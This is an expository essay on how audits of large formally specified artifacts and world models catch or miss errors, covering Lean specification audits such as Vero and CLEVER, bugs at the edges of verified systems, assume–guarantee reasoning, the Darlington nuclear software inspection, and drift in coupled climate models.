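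A proof checker spares reviewers a lot of reading. According to *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), nobody needs to trust the proofs or the intermediate statements, because Lean checks them all. Reviewers still have to ask whether the specification is correct, whether it covers the right properties, and what it assumes.

Reviewers also have to read the definitions the specification uses, which may be in another file. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) gives an example from school algebra. For non-negative numbers a and b, √(ab) is never more than (a + b)/2. Suppose someone states this in Lean for all a and b whose sum is at least zero. With a = 10 and b = −1, the left side is the square root of −10, which most readers would call undefined. But Lean's library defines the square root of a negative number as zero, so the claim becomes 0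 ≤ 4.5 and the proof succeeds.

Mickus and Petkevičius also audited ten linked projects in which many contributors were trying to prove that computers can multiply integers faster than the standard bound. The projects' website marked five as "Proved". Three of these had proofs of the full claim, but the other two covered only special cases with fixed constants.

### How Vero's specifications were refuted

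To build Vero, AI agents translated code from 43 repositories into Lean in stages, and a person had to approve each stage before the next began. Thirty of the repositories were ordinary Python code without specifications, so an agent first drafted specifications in plain language, and a person reviewed the drafts before the agent formalised them. Each repository took several hours to a few days of human work, and people reviewed all 2,705 specifications.

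Ye and colleagues then let AI agents try to refute the specifications. They had written each specification as a condition that any program might or might not meet, so an agent could ask whether a suitable program was possible at all. Lean checked three kinds of refutation:

- A disproof shows that the reference program, which the curators supplied as a correct example, does not meet the specifications.
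- An impossibility proof shows that no program could meet a particular specification.
- A joint-impossibility proof shows that some program could meet each specification in a group, but no single program could meet them all.

For a group of specifications S₁ to Sₖ, a joint-impossibility proof establishes that each can be met separately, and that

there is no program p for which S₁(p), S₂(p), … and Sₖ(p) all hold.

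This kind of proof matters most when reviewers approve specifications one at a time, because each specification in such a group would pass if a reviewer checked only whether some program could meet it.

The agents found 38 defective specifications in nine repositories, plus six groups of specifications that could not all be satisfied together. People compared every refutation with the original source code, because proving a specification wrong does not show how to fix it.

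### Two rules for the character "="

One of the refutations concerned Base64, a way of writing any data as text using 64 characters: the capital and small letters, the digits, "+" and "/". When the data do not fill the last group of characters, the encoder adds "=" as padding.

A repository called verdict, which deals with digital certificates, contains a function that looks up a single character. The function returns a value for each of the 64 ordinary characters, "padding" for the padding character, and "invalid" for anything else. Computers store characters as numbers, with "+" as 43, "/" as 47, the digits as 48 to 57, the capitals as 65 to 90 and the small letters as 97 to 122. The rejection rule required the function to return "invalid" for every number in the gaps:

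- below 43
- 44 to 46
- 58 to 64
- 91 to 96
- above 122

A separate padding rule required the function to return "padding" for "=", which has character code 61. The rejection rule required it to return "invalid" for every code in the gap from 58 to 64, so no function could satisfy both rules.

A programmer could easily satisfy either rule alone. Neither human review nor Lean's automatic checks of the text had caught the conflict, yet the agent's proof was essentially one line, stating that 61 is more than 57 and less than 65. The curators fixed the rejection rule by making an exception for 61.

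Even this error is arguably local, because a reviewer who knew Base64 well could have noticed from the rejection rule alone that one of its gaps contained a legal character. But the rule lists the gaps in the alphabet correctly, so it looks right to anyone thinking only of the 64 ordinary characters.

### Why there were so few direct conflicts

Ye and colleagues sorted the 38 defects by type:

| Type of defect | Specifications | Share | Repositories |
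|---|---|---|---|
| Mistranslated definition or meaning | 18 | 47.4% | 3 |
| Missing condition on inputs or operations | 17 | 44.7% | 6 |
| Reference program does not match the specification | 2 | 5.3% | 1 |
| Direct conflict between specifications | 1 | 2.6% | 1 |

The missing conditions were often ones a human reader would take for granted. Three specifications for operations that combine two rows of bits required the result to be as long as the first row. The program cuts the result to the length of the shorter row, so this requirement fails whenever the second row is shorter. Neighbouring specifications already included the condition that both rows have the same length. In another repository, three specifications were supposed to hold for any method of comparing two keys. An agent refuted them with a nonsensical method that gave the same answer for every pair, and the curators then added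 basic rules that any comparison must obey.

Repairs can be wrong too. Four other specifications about rows of bits failed when a row was so long that the count of its 1s no longer fit in a 64-bit number. The curators' first correction failed for even longer rows, and a second AI auditor rejected it. The curators finally proved that the reference program met the repaired versions of all seven specifications about rows of bits, which is stronger evidence than showing that an old counterexample no longer works.

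One of the 38 defects in Vero (2.6%) was a direct conflict, while interface errors made up 39% to 68% of the errors in the older software studies. This is evidence that cross-fragment errors don't dominate every audit. A checker with the definitions and the reference program would have found nearly all of Vero's defects by checking each specification individually.

But the true share of cross-fragment errors is probably higher than 2.6%, because the table leaves out the six jointly impossible groups. Adding them would raise the share to at most 7 in 44, or 16%. The people who approved a repository stage by stage probably also knew its neighbouring specifications, whereas auditors divided by discipline would not.

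A proof that no program can satisfy all the fragments together detects only contradictions. In the toy world model, one fragment outputs mean demand and the other needs peak demand as input, but a program could still satisfy both as written. Such a proof could expose the mismatch only if someone had also written down which quantity each fragment refers to.

Mistranslated definitions cause a different problem, because one wrong definition can make every specification that uses it wrong while the text of each still looks right. Sixteen of the 18 affected specifications were in one repository. A reviewer who approves only the specifications cannot find the error, because it is in the definition.

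More faulty specifications may remain among the 219 of Vero's 2,705 that no AI agent managed to prove, even after the curators had repaired the known defects. One repository, a smart contract that works like a piggy bank, suggests which kinds of specifications go unproved. All eight attempts proved the same 17 of its 23 specifications and failed on the other six. The 17 concern a single call to the contract, such as an attempt to insert a negative amount, while the six concern everything that can happen over a sequence of transactions and so are closest to the behaviour of the whole system.

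### Contradictions between texts by different authors

Joint-impossibility proofs can also show that two texts written by different people contradict each other. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) used them to find programming tasks whose descriptions contradict their tests. One AI agent turns the description into a formal specification without seeing the tests, and another formalises the tests. A third connects the two, and Lean checks whether any program could satisfy both.

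Biyani and Dvijotham measured how well this works by altering the tests of real bug-fixing tasks to contradict the task descriptions. With the best-performing model, the system proved a conflict in 51.1% of these tasks. On the same tasks with their original tests, it wrongly reported a conflict 6% of the time. It also proved eight of 22 conflicts that had arisen naturally in open-source projects.

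A proof of this kind shows only that the two formal versions conflict. When Biyani and Dvijotham checked 60 of the proofs by hand, 52 represented the original texts faithfully. In an audit, a person would still need to read both versions before concluding that two teams disagreed, but that is much less work than searching for the disagreement.

### What a second specification revealed

Vero's audit could find only specifications that were false or impossible to meet. Specifications that are too weak, like the one for the bank, pass such an audit because many programs meet them. Someone has to compare specifications with the original description to find the weak ones.

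Wang and colleagues reviewed the specifications and programs for 300 of their programming problems. AI models had written this material, which had already passed tests and a review by other AI models. One of the researchers, who had experience with Lean, compared each part with the problem description. To record an error, the reviewer had to supply a test case that exposed it, a written explanation and a corrected file.

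Wang and colleagues confirmed errors in 22 of the 300 problems (7.3%), and this review had found all but one of them. Ten errors were in the programs, ten in the conditions on correct answers and three in the conditions on valid inputs; one problem had two errors. Only three of the 14 specification errors described earlier turned up in both the review and the proof attempts. Across the full set of 3,037 problems, proof attempts also exposed wrong formal statements in 31 problems that had passed every test and AI review.

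A separate review of 100 specifications by the researchers' own trained models found ten errors, all of them missing conditions on inputs. Some specifications left out the allowed range of a number, for example, and others left out a guarantee about the input's structure. Vero also had many defects of this kind. In a large artifact, a fragment's inputs often come from other fragments, so a missing condition can become an interface error when the fragments are connected.

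*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audited CLEVER, a set of 161 programming problems with reference specifications written by people. AI agents wrote a new specification for each problem from its description, without seeing the reference, and then tried to prove that the two were equivalent. If they failed, they had to explain whether one of the specifications was wrong or both were defensible readings of the description.

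The audit found errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications, and CLEVER's authors accepted all of these findings. In 48 of the 80, the writer made a known kind of mistake in writing Lean. The most common was to join a condition and its consequence with "and" instead of "if … then". In the bank example, the specification would then require that the account does not exist and that its balance after creation is zero. This fails as soon as a single account exists. Another 12 specifications grouped their symbols differently from how the writer intended.

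Proving programs correct would have exposed only about half of the faulty specifications. Claude, one of the three AI systems in the audit, proved a program correct against the reference in 34 of the faulty entries. An organisation that treated a completed proof as a sign-off would have approved all 34.

Comparing two specifications can also miss errors. CLEVER counts two specifications as equivalent if exactly the same programs meet both. Two impossible specifications pass this test because no program meets either, and the agents proved equivalences of this kind. In another problem, both specifications relied on the same faulty helper definition, so the proof of equivalence succeeded and the researchers found the fault only by inspection. They suggest requiring an example program that meets each specification, which would rule out impossible specifications but not the shared mistake.

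In 13 further problems, the reference was sound but the agents never produced an equivalent specification, because they had read the description in a different but equally defensible way. Most differences between the readings concerned inputs at the edge of what the description allowed. If two teams working on neighbouring fragments differed in this way, each fragment could pass review and the combination would contain an interface error.

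Vero's 38 defects were 1.4% of its specifications, the 14 specification errors in AUXSPEC affected 4.7% of the reviewed problems, and CLEVER's error rate was 50%. Much of the gap comes from differences in method. Vero counted only specifications that an agent could refute, while the CLEVER audit also counted those that were too weak. The AUXSPEC specifications had passed extensive automatic checks before anyone reviewed them. The figures show that the error rate for approved specifications can be very high, even for short ones written by people, but they don't give a general rate because the methods differ.

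### Bugs where the proofs stop

A verified program runs alongside unverified software, and its proof relies on assumptions about that software. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined the boundary between verified and unverified code in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of data on several computers. Each came with a machine-checked proof that it handles the copies correctly.

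The researchers found 16 bugs. None was in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, although the team spent more than eight months looking for bugs there. Unverified systems of the same kind have many protocol bugs, so the proofs seem to have worked very well for the parts they covered. The bugs were in these places:

| Where the bug was | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network and disk | 11 |
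| Tools that run or support the verification | 3 |
| Specifications | 2 |

All 11 bugs in the connecting code arose because it did not behave as the verified part required. Verdi's server, for example, was written as if a single read from the network would return a client's whole request. Networks often deliver a request in pieces, and the server crashed when it tried to interpret an incomplete one.

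Chapar assumed that the network never delivers a message twice, but it used a type of connection that can. Fonseca and colleagues constructed a case in which this gave a wrong answer:

1. One user stores "NA" under a label and then replaces it with "Request".
2. A second user reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under another label.
3. The network delivers the original "NA" message again, and a server applies it a second time.
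4. A third user on that server sees "Reply", but finds "NA" where the request should be.

Chapar's proof was supposed to guarantee that nobody sees an effect without its cause. The algorithm does guarantee this on a reliable network, and the network code does what such code normally does, so the error is in the interface between them.

The faulty components typically had only a few hundred lines, while the three systems had between 20,000 and 54,000 lines each, so the boundary is a good place to concentrate effort. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing toolkit for this boundary that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. Their sample was small, and they looked mainly at source code and specifications, so they may have missed problems elsewhere, such as in the operating system.

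Similar problems have since turned up in widely used software. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries with formally verified parts. Nine were in unverified code, including a byte-order mistake that made decryption fail in part of the messaging app Signal. *The Verification Facade* (2026), from Kobeissi's company Symbolic Software, puts the total at 16 across six projects, including wrong formal specifications and false proofs.

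Kobeissi also examined hax, a tool that translates code from the programming language Rust into another language, in which people write the proofs. The proofs then apply to the translation, and *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes ways it can differ from the original. Replying to the criticism of the libraries in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) wrote that developers need to be precise about what they have verified and that his team was revising its documentation accordingly.

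Some proofs leave out the connections between components. *SoK* cites OpenVM, a system for proving that a computer has carried out a calculation correctly. The proofs about OpenVM itself cover the rules for individual components but assume that the mechanism linking them is sound. Someone who saw a proof for every component could easily conclude, wrongly, that the whole system was verified.

*SafeJIT* (2026) is the case closest to a world model. It describes a verified program that generates machine code while it runs. The proof relies on a model of how the processor and operating system behave. Two bugs survived testing and the proof for a while because the model contained the same optimistic assumptions as the program, which an AI agent had written. The developers then asked an agent based on a different AI model to look for unrealistic assumptions, and it found both problems within minutes.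 After the developers corrected the model of the processor and operating system, the old proofs failed at the places where the code was wrong.

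## When correct pieces guarantee a correct whole

In many of the failures described so far, one fragment relied on something that another did not provide. If every fragment provides what the others rely on, approving the fragments separately can be enough. Computer scientists call this kind of argument assume–guarantee reasoning, and they have worked out fairly precisely when it is valid.

### The basic rule

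Take two fragments, A and B. Suppose A delivers a guarantee G whenever its surroundings deliver E, and B delivers E whatever its surroundings do. Then A and B together deliver G. In symbols, with ⊨ for "satisfies" and A ∥ B for the two fragments connected:

if A ⊨ (E ⇒ G) and B ⊨ E, then A ∥ B ⊨ G.

In the toy world model, A is the grid fragment and B is the epidemic fragment. Their authors might write these contracts:

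| | Epidemic fragment | Grid fragment |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes | Nothing | The number it receives is the highest demand at any moment of the day |
| Guarantees | The number it sends is the mean demand over the day | It predicts a blackout on every day when demand exceeds supply |

The rule applies only if the epidemic fragment's guarantee implies the grid fragment's assumption. Here it doesn't, because the epidemic fragment guarantees a figure for mean demand, while the grid fragment assumes one for peak demand, which is higher. The grid fragment's assumption exposes the mismatch. If both contracts had specified only "daily demand, megawatts", the guarantee would have matched the assumption and the error would have gone unnoticed.

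Abadi and Lamport (1993), in *Composing Specifications*, extend the rule to any number of components. Each component i has an assumption Eᵢ and a guarantee Mᵢ. The whole system should deliver M as long as the world outside it satisfies E. Apart from a complication with circular arguments, it does so if:

1. each component delivers Mᵢ whenever its surroundings satisfy Eᵢ
2. every Eᵢ follows from E and the components' guarantees
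3. the components' guarantees together imply M.

Approving every fragment establishes only the first condition. An organisation can also divide the second among many people, because each person only has to compare one fragment's assumptions with its neighbours' guarantees. The third is harder to divide because it concerns all the guarantees at once. However, the conclusion is itself a contract, with assumption E and guarantee M, so the organisation can work in layers. An artifact of 10,000 fragments could consist of a hundred subsystems, each with a hundred fragments and its own contract, so that nobody would have to consider more than about a hundred contracts at a time.

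### When each fragment relies on the other

The second condition allows loops, in which A relies on B and B relies on A. The later version of the toy model has one, between demand and power cuts. Suppose the two contracts are:

- The peak stays between 1,200 and 1,400 megawatts, provided that the cuts stay between zero and two hours a day.
- The cuts stay between zero and two hours a day, provided that the peak stays between 1,200 and 1,400 megawatts.

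Each contract is true of its fragment. It is tempting to conclude that both ranges always hold, and in this case they do. But the same reasoning fails for another pair of contracts:

- The peak eventually settles at a constant level, provided that the hours of cuts eventually do.
- The hours of cuts eventually settle at a constant level, provided that the peak eventually does.

These are also true, since a constant input to either fragment produces a constant output. But the combined model alternates forever between two hours of cuts and none, so it never settles.

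Lamport's *A Science of Concurrent Programs* (2025) gives a more extreme case, in which each fragment's contract guarantees something impossible, such as 0 = 1, provided that the other fragment makes it true first. Each fragment satisfies its contract because the condition is never met. Naive circular reasoning would conclude that 0 = 1, from which anything can be proved.

In *Proofs of Networks of Processes* (1981), Misra and Chandy developed a method for proving facts about a network of processes from a pair of assertions about each process. In *Assumption/Guarantee Specifications in Linear-Time Temporal Logic*, Jonsson and Tsay explain that the solution is to read each contract one step at a time. A fragment must meet its guarantee at the start without relying on the assumption. After that, it must meet its guarantee up to the current step if its surroundings have met the assumption up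 to the previous step.

With this reading, the argument about the two ranges is no longer circular. On the first day there have been no cuts, so the peak is 1,400 megawatts, which is in range. Under the contracts, the first day's cuts are therefore in range, so the second day's peak is too, and so on for every later day. The promise of 0 = 1 fails at the start because neither fragment can rely on the other yet.

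A promise to settle eventually has no first failure, because a fragment doesn't break it on any particular day. Computer scientists distinguish between safety properties, where something bad never happens, and liveness properties, where something good eventually does. Abadi and Lamport proved in 1993 that circular reasoning is valid if all the assumptions are safety properties. The guarantees may include liveness properties, as long as no other fragment's assumption depends on them.

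Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, write the step-by-step reading into the contract, so a guarantee must hold for at least one step longer than its assumption. This adds no practical requirement for real components. To satisfy only the looser reading, a component would have to break its guarantee before its surroundings broke the assumption, and its behavior can't depend on what they will do later.

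Experts can easily get this reasoning wrong. In a note on *Composing Specifications*, Lamport recalls that he and Abadi convinced themselves of incorrect results several times, and found the errors only when they tried to write structured proofs. A sound rule can also be too weak. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* (2000) shows that several sound circular rules cannot prove some true facts about a combined system, so a failed proof does not always mean the system is faulty.

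### Properties that get lost in combination

Something similar to the settling example can happen in programs that exchange messages. Abadi and Lamport describe one component that sends a "1" only after it receives a "2", and another that sends a "2" only after it receives a "1". Each works correctly with a partner that sends first, but if they are connected to each other, both wait forever. Programmers call this a deadlock.

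The contracts could prevent this. If one component's contract guaranteed that it would send its first message without waiting, the other component could rely on that guarantee and the basic rule would apply. But a specification with only safety properties would not reveal the deadlock because, as Abadi and Lamport point out, a system that does nothing satisfies any safety property.

Some properties, such as secrecy, are neither safety nor liveness properties. A system keeps secrets if its published information reveals nothing about its secret activity. Nobody can judge this from a single run, because it depends on what else could have happened while the published information stayed the same. McCullough (1987), in *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property*, raised the problem that components that are each secure in this sense can still form an insecure system.

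For example, suppose two offices handle secret letters. At noon each office announces whether the total number of letters it received and sent that morning was odd or even. Each office sends a random number of letters, so its announcement alone reveals nothing about how many it received.

Now suppose the second office corresponds only with the first, while the first also receives letters from outside. Both offices count every letter that passes between them. If one announces "odd" and the other "even", the difference can only come from the outside letters, so the public learns that an odd number of letters came from outside. The second office's random letters would have hidden what it received, but the first office counted them too.

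The leak depends on the loop between the offices. Zakinthinos and Lee proved McCullough's conjecture that a standard version of this property, non-interference, survives when components are connected without feedback. They also gave a method of connecting components that preserves it when there is feedback. McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, described a stricter property, restrictiveness, which a system has whenever all its components have it. Designers can therefore prevent such leaks by choosing a property or a way of connecting components that keeps the whole system secure. When there is feedback, a reviewer can't ensure this just by confirming that each component is secure in the ordinary sense.

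McLean (1996), in *A general theory of composition for a class of "possibilistic" properties*, reports that computer security researchers had struggled with the problem since McCullough's first paper. World models may raise similar difficulties. The probability of a blackout is also a property of the whole set of possible runs, and the plan Dalrymple and colleagues describe depends on bounds on such probabilities. An audit would need other rules for combining those bounds.

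### Whether the extra work pays

Lamport became sceptical of the method. In 1995 he and Abadi had applied their rule for combining contracts only to toy examples. In *Composition*, Lamport (1998) argued that splitting a proof by component usually adds work, because somebody has to invent the assumptions and check that they fit together. He made exceptions for proofs that a computer can check in parts but not as a whole, and for components that people want to reuse in several systems. In his 2025 book he wrote that he still knew of no case in which industry had used the method to split a proof, and that reusable components with precise specifications and complex interactions "do not seem to exist now".

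His objection concerns the total length of a proof, but the problem in an audit is that nobody can read the whole artifact. A longer argument in readable pieces may therefore be better than a shorter one that no single person can follow. Computers can also check far more of the parts than they could in 1998, so his exception now covers more cases. But without industrial use, there is little evidence of how well people write such contracts for a large system.

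### The Darlington inspection

The inspection of software at the Darlington nuclear station in Ontario, Canada, comes closer to a practical test. When the station was ready to start up in the late 1980s, its two emergency shutdown systems were the first nuclear safety systems in the country to run on software, with about 20,000 lines of code between them. The operator, Ontario Hydro, had tested the programs extensively, but its requirements documents were not detailed enough to check the code against. The regulator had never judged such software, so it asked the computer scientist David Parnas for advice.

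Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2011), in *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry*, describe his method, which had four steps:

1. The operator and the reactor's manufacturer wrote a mathematically precise description of what each shutdown system should do, in the form of tables.
2. A team of analysts read the code and wrote tables for each subprogram, stating its outputs directly in terms of its inputs.
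3. A separate team compared the two sets of tables and analysed every mathematical difference to see whether it would change the system's behaviour.
4. The operator and manufacturer went through the results with the regulator in a meeting led by an independent consultant.

One of the subprograms averages the readings of power detectors in groups of three. Its code appears in Kelly, in *Parnas Tables*, a talk by a participant in the inspection. In simplified form, a table for its result would look like this:

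| Condition | Average power for the group |
|---|---|
| At least one detector gives a valid reading, and the sum of the valid readings is within limits | The sum divided by the number of valid readings |
| Otherwise | A fixed default value |

Because the rows are supposed to cover every case exactly once, a reviewer can check for gaps and overlaps. The real subprogram is more complicated because it takes in one reading per run and has to remember earlier ones. It has 34 executable lines, but Kelly estimates that its tables would fill about 21 pages. The complete set of tables filled 24 binders.

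A table of this kind serves as a contract, so a reviewer who reaches a call to another subprogram can use that subprogram's table instead of reading its code. Parnas makes this a principle of his method in *Software Inspections We Can Trust*. Reviewers write a precise summary of each small section and use the summaries when they inspect other sections.

The teams did nearly everything by hand. Kelly and many of his colleagues worked 60 to 70 hours a week for a year. He gives the cost as $18 million in one place and upwards of $30 million in another, or roughly $900 to $1,500 per line of code. Ontario Hydro agreed reluctantly. Kelly estimates that the finished but idle station was costing about $1.8 million a day in interest, so an $18 million inspection would cost the same as ten days' interest, as long as it did not delay the licence. Wassyng and colleagues report that the delay in getting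 approval was extremely costly.

How much the inspection found is less clear. According to lecture slides from the University of Limerick (2005), an inspection at a nuclear plant, apparently Darlington, found 218 discrepancies in software that had already been carefully tested for six years. A discrepancy is not necessarily a dangerous error, since the code and the tables can differ in ways that don't matter. Kelly concluded that the money had bought "no increase in safety".

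The same slides report only one error in the following 15 years of use and change. The inspection was not the only reason for this impressive record. The regulator gave Darlington a conditional licence that allowed no changes to the software, because judging the safety of any change might have meant repeating the whole inspection. Ontario Hydro had to redesign the programs and developed a new method for doing so. The engineers wrote requirements and designs as tables from the start and compared them in smaller steps. They also put each feature that was likely to change in its own module. Any changes during those 15 years were therefore probably made to the redesigned software.

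For the redesigned software, the regulator chose a slice through the finished product and reviewed it with the developers, instead of checking everything again. The developers could not predict which slice it would choose. Wassyng and colleagues consider this sufficient when the regulator already trusts the people and the process. A slice can reveal widespread poor work, but it will probably miss a single error elsewhere.

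Kelly also criticised the original inspection for focusing on whether the code met its requirements and paying too little attention to whether those requirements served their purpose. In his view, it also ignored the operating system's kernel, the compiler and the timing of the programs, much as the proofs of other verified systems did not cover the software around them.

### What remains for people

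A computer can check whether formal contracts fit together, but people still have to judge whether the contracts are true of the world and whether they leave anything out. In particular, somebody must vouch for E, the assumption about the world outside the artifact, because no fragment guarantees it. Abadi and Lamport give the example of a keyboard program written on the assumption that nobody presses two keys at once. The program cannot prevent a user from doing so.

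Ordinary reviews are poorly suited to this work. *Active Design Reviews* (Parnas and Weiss, 1985) describes the usual procedure for software designs. Reviewers receive a mass of documents three or four weeks in advance, read what they can, and then attend a large meeting where the designers explain the design. The paper lists nine faults in this procedure. For example, often nobody is responsible for any particular part, and reviewers who feel unsure can avoid embarrassment by saying nothing. Errors can also go unnoticed because they lie in unstated assumptions.

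Parnas and Weiss tried a different approach while redeveloping the flight software for the A-7E, a US Navy aircraft. They define an interface as the set of assumptions that the programmers of one module make about the behaviour of another, and they had the designers list the important ones. Reviewers then answered written questions such as "Which assumptions tell you that this function can be implemented as described?" A reviewer could have answered yes without reading anything if the designers had asked only whether any assumption justified the function.

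They also gave different questions to different people. For the modules that dealt with the aircraft's devices, these included:

| Question | Who answered it |
|---|---|
| Are the assumptions true of this device and of any likely replacement? | An expert on the device |
| Do the lists contain every assumption that programs using the device need? | A programmer who had worked with such devices |
| Do the assumptions agree with the module's functions, and are they enough to implement them? | An aircraft programmer who need not know the device |

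Parnas and Weiss thought that unfamiliarity with the device might even help with the third question, presumably because an outsider can't fill gaps from memory. Software could now do much of that comparison if the contracts are formal. The first two questions, about truth and completeness, still need people who know the subject.

Parnas and Weiss say they found many more errors this way than a conventional review would have, but they give no counts. They also asked a few people for an overall review, in case the questions had not covered everything.

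One assumption they wrote down was that the aircraft's software could treat a change of operating mode as instantaneous. The toy world model contains a similar assumption, that people respond to power cuts the following day. Comparing contracts would not reveal that this is false. But if the people who wrote the epidemic fragment had listed it, a reviewer who knew how quickly people in the city react could have rejected it without running the model.

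This works only for assumptions that somebody thinks to write down. Lamport points out that a proof cannot detect errors in details that the specification omits. Parnas and Weiss did not want designers to list assumptions that apply to every design. Programmers on one project may agree on which assumptions those are, but an epidemiologist and a power engineer may not, and each could leave out the one that the other most needed to see.

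## World models built from separately tested parts

Running a combined model sometimes exposes an assumption that nobody wrote down. Climate scientists have been joining models of the atmosphere to models of the ocean since the late 1960s (Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change [IPCC], 2007). Editors of large medical vocabularies similarly use software to work out what their separate definitions imply together. In both cases, specialists build and check parts of a description of the world, and those parts have to work as a whole.

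### Two acceptable models, one drifting climate

In the Hamburg climate model described in *A global coupled atmosphere-ocean model* (1989), the ocean part supplies the sea surface temperature and ice thickness, and the atmosphere part supplies the wind and the flows of heat and fresh water. Each part settled into a stable state when the modellers ran it alone, but the combined model drifted towards a colder climate.

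Sausen, Barthel and Hasselmann (1988), in *Coupled ocean-atmosphere models with flux correction*, report that this was the usual result, even when modellers had tested each part carefully against observations. They illustrate the problem with a toy climate that has only two temperatures, 286 kelvins for the atmosphere (T_A) and 288 for the ocean (T_O). A kelvin is the same size as a degree Celsius. In a steady climate, each part gains as much heat as it loses:

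S_A + k(T_O − T_A) = L_A · T_A

S_O − k(T_O − T_A) = L_O · T_O

Here S is the sunlight a part absorbs, L sets how much heat it radiates away, and k sets how much heat passes from the ocean to the atmosphere. Sausen and colleagues then made a slightly wrong copy of this climate, with L_A 0.9% too low and L_O 2.1% too low, so that both parts radiate too little. The rest follows from the equations:

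1. The modellers test the atmosphere alone and give it the observed ocean temperature. Because k is about twenty times L_A, the exchange of heat with the ocean holds the atmosphere near its proper temperature, and it ends up only 0.12 degrees too warm. The ocean, tested with the observed air temperature, is 0.20 degrees too warm.
2. In these tests the atmosphere takes 18.8 watts per square metre from the ocean, while the ocean gives up 22.0. Neither test result suffers, because the observed temperatures stay fixed however much heat a model adds or removes.
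3. Once the modellers join the parts, the heat that leaves the ocean has to enter the atmosphere. The surplus of 3.2 watts can escape only as radiation. The two parts together radiate just 0.86 watts more for each degree they warm, so they have to warm by nearly four degrees.
4. In the toy climate, sea ice melts as the ocean warms from 290 to 295 kelvins, and open water absorbs up to 5 watts more sunlight. The atmosphere finally settles 9.6 degrees too warm and the ocean 9.9.

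Comparing the two heat flows before joining the models would have revealed the gap between 18.8 and 22.0, but in a real model that comparison may not be enough. The IPCC notes that an imbalance much smaller than the accuracy of the observations can send a coupled model into an unrealistic state. A reviewer could therefore check each part against the best available measurements, find no error, and still approve two parts that drift once joined.

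Sausen and colleagues also joined a detailed model of the world's oceans to a simple model of the atmosphere. The surface temperature started at 16.1°C and fell by 1.9 degrees in the first ten years and by a total of 4.1 degrees over a hundred. In the North Atlantic, heat even flowed in opposite directions in the two models. The researchers concede that the atmosphere model was too crude for the pair to be used in research, so these figures are best read as an illustration.

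Some of a coupled model's error may come from the interaction between its parts rather than from either part. *Modification of surface fluxes from component models in global coupled models* describes the errors in one such model as a combination of faults in the components and further errors from the interaction of atmosphere and ocean.

### How a loop multiplies small errors

The drift is so large because the atmosphere and the ocean form a loop, in which each part's output is the other's input. A simpler loop shows the arithmetic. Suppose that something warms the climate by one degree. One module of a world model predicts that each degree of warming melts 4 million square kilometres of sea ice, and another predicts that each million square kilometres lost adds 0.2 degrees. (These figures are invented.) The first degree therefore causes another 0.8 degrees, which causes another 0.64, and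 so on. If b is the initial warming and g is the loop gain, here 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, the total is

b + bg + bg² + … = b / (1 − g),

which comes to 5 degrees.

If each module's figure were 2.5% too high, at 4.1 and 0.205, both modules would pass a test that allows errors of up to 5%. But the loop gain would become 0.8405, and the total would rise to 6.27 degrees, 25% too high. If the melting ice had no further effect on temperature, the modules would form a chain instead of a loop. They would then predict 0.8405 degrees of extra warming instead of 0.8, an error of about 5%.

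The damage depends heavily on the loop gain:

| Correct loop gain | Correct total warming | Total with both modules 2.5% too high | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.27 | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.11 | 5.3% |
| 0.8 | 5.00 | 6.27 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 10.0 | 18.4 | 84% |
| 0.95 | 20.0 | 525 | about 2,500% |

With a correct gain of 0.96, the same errors would push the gain above one, and the predicted warming would have no limit.

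The toy climate of Sausen and colleagues works the same way. If its ocean is one degree too warm, the atmosphere becomes about 0.95 degrees too warm, and an atmosphere one degree too warm makes the ocean about 0.97 degrees too warm. The loop gain, the product of these two effects, is about 0.92, which is enough to turn errors of 0.12 and 0.20 degrees into errors of nearly four degrees. While the ice is melting, the gain is slightly above one, so the temperatures keep climbing until the ice is gone.

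Some loops shrink errors instead. If the second module's effect opposed the first, with a gain of −0.8, the same two mistakes would change the result by only about 2%. But not every quantity has a stabilising loop. The IPCC's *Working Group I* report of 2001 notes that the saltiness of the sea surface has no direct effect on how much fresh water reaches it, so there is no direct feedback to correct an error. A model that kept adding too much fresh water at high latitudes could shut down a major ocean current system in its simulation.

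This makes it hard to set a tolerance for reviewing a single fragment. To keep the total within 5% when the loop gain is 0.8, each module has to be accurate to about 0.6%, and its reviewers can't know this unless somebody tells them about the loop. The total can also be accurate when the modules are not. If one module were 2.5% too high and the other 2.5% too low, the total would be off by only 0.25%, and replacing either with a perfect module would make the combined model worse.

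### Adjusting the flows

Sausen and colleagues proposed removing the drift with a method called flux correction or flux adjustment. Modellers calculate the imbalance in the flows between the two parts and add a constant to cancel it. In the toy climate, this means taking 2.0 watts per square metre from the atmosphere and 1.2 from the ocean, which cancels the surplus of 3.2. Both parts then stay at the temperatures they had when tested alone. In the detailed ocean model with its simple atmosphere, the adjustment kept average air temperatures within 0.01 degrees of their starting values for a hundred years.

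The researchers wanted a model that would also respond correctly to a change, such as an increase in greenhouse gases. They tested this in the toy climate by making the atmosphere radiate about 2% less heat. For comparison, they tried a cruder fix that continually pulls both temperatures back towards their observed values.

| Version of the toy climate | Error in air temperature before the change (degrees) | Warming of the air after the change (degrees) |
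|---|---|---|
| Correct model | 0 | 9.08 |
| Atmosphere alone, with a fixed ocean | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Joined, no correction | 9.57 | 3.53 |
| Joined, pulled back towards observations | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Joined, with flux adjustment | 0.12 | 9.18 |

Three of the imperfect versions reproduce the present climate almost equally well, but one predicts over fifty times as much warming as another. An auditor who compared them only with present temperatures could not tell which to trust. The uncorrected model also underestimates the warming, because its ice melts before the change begins.

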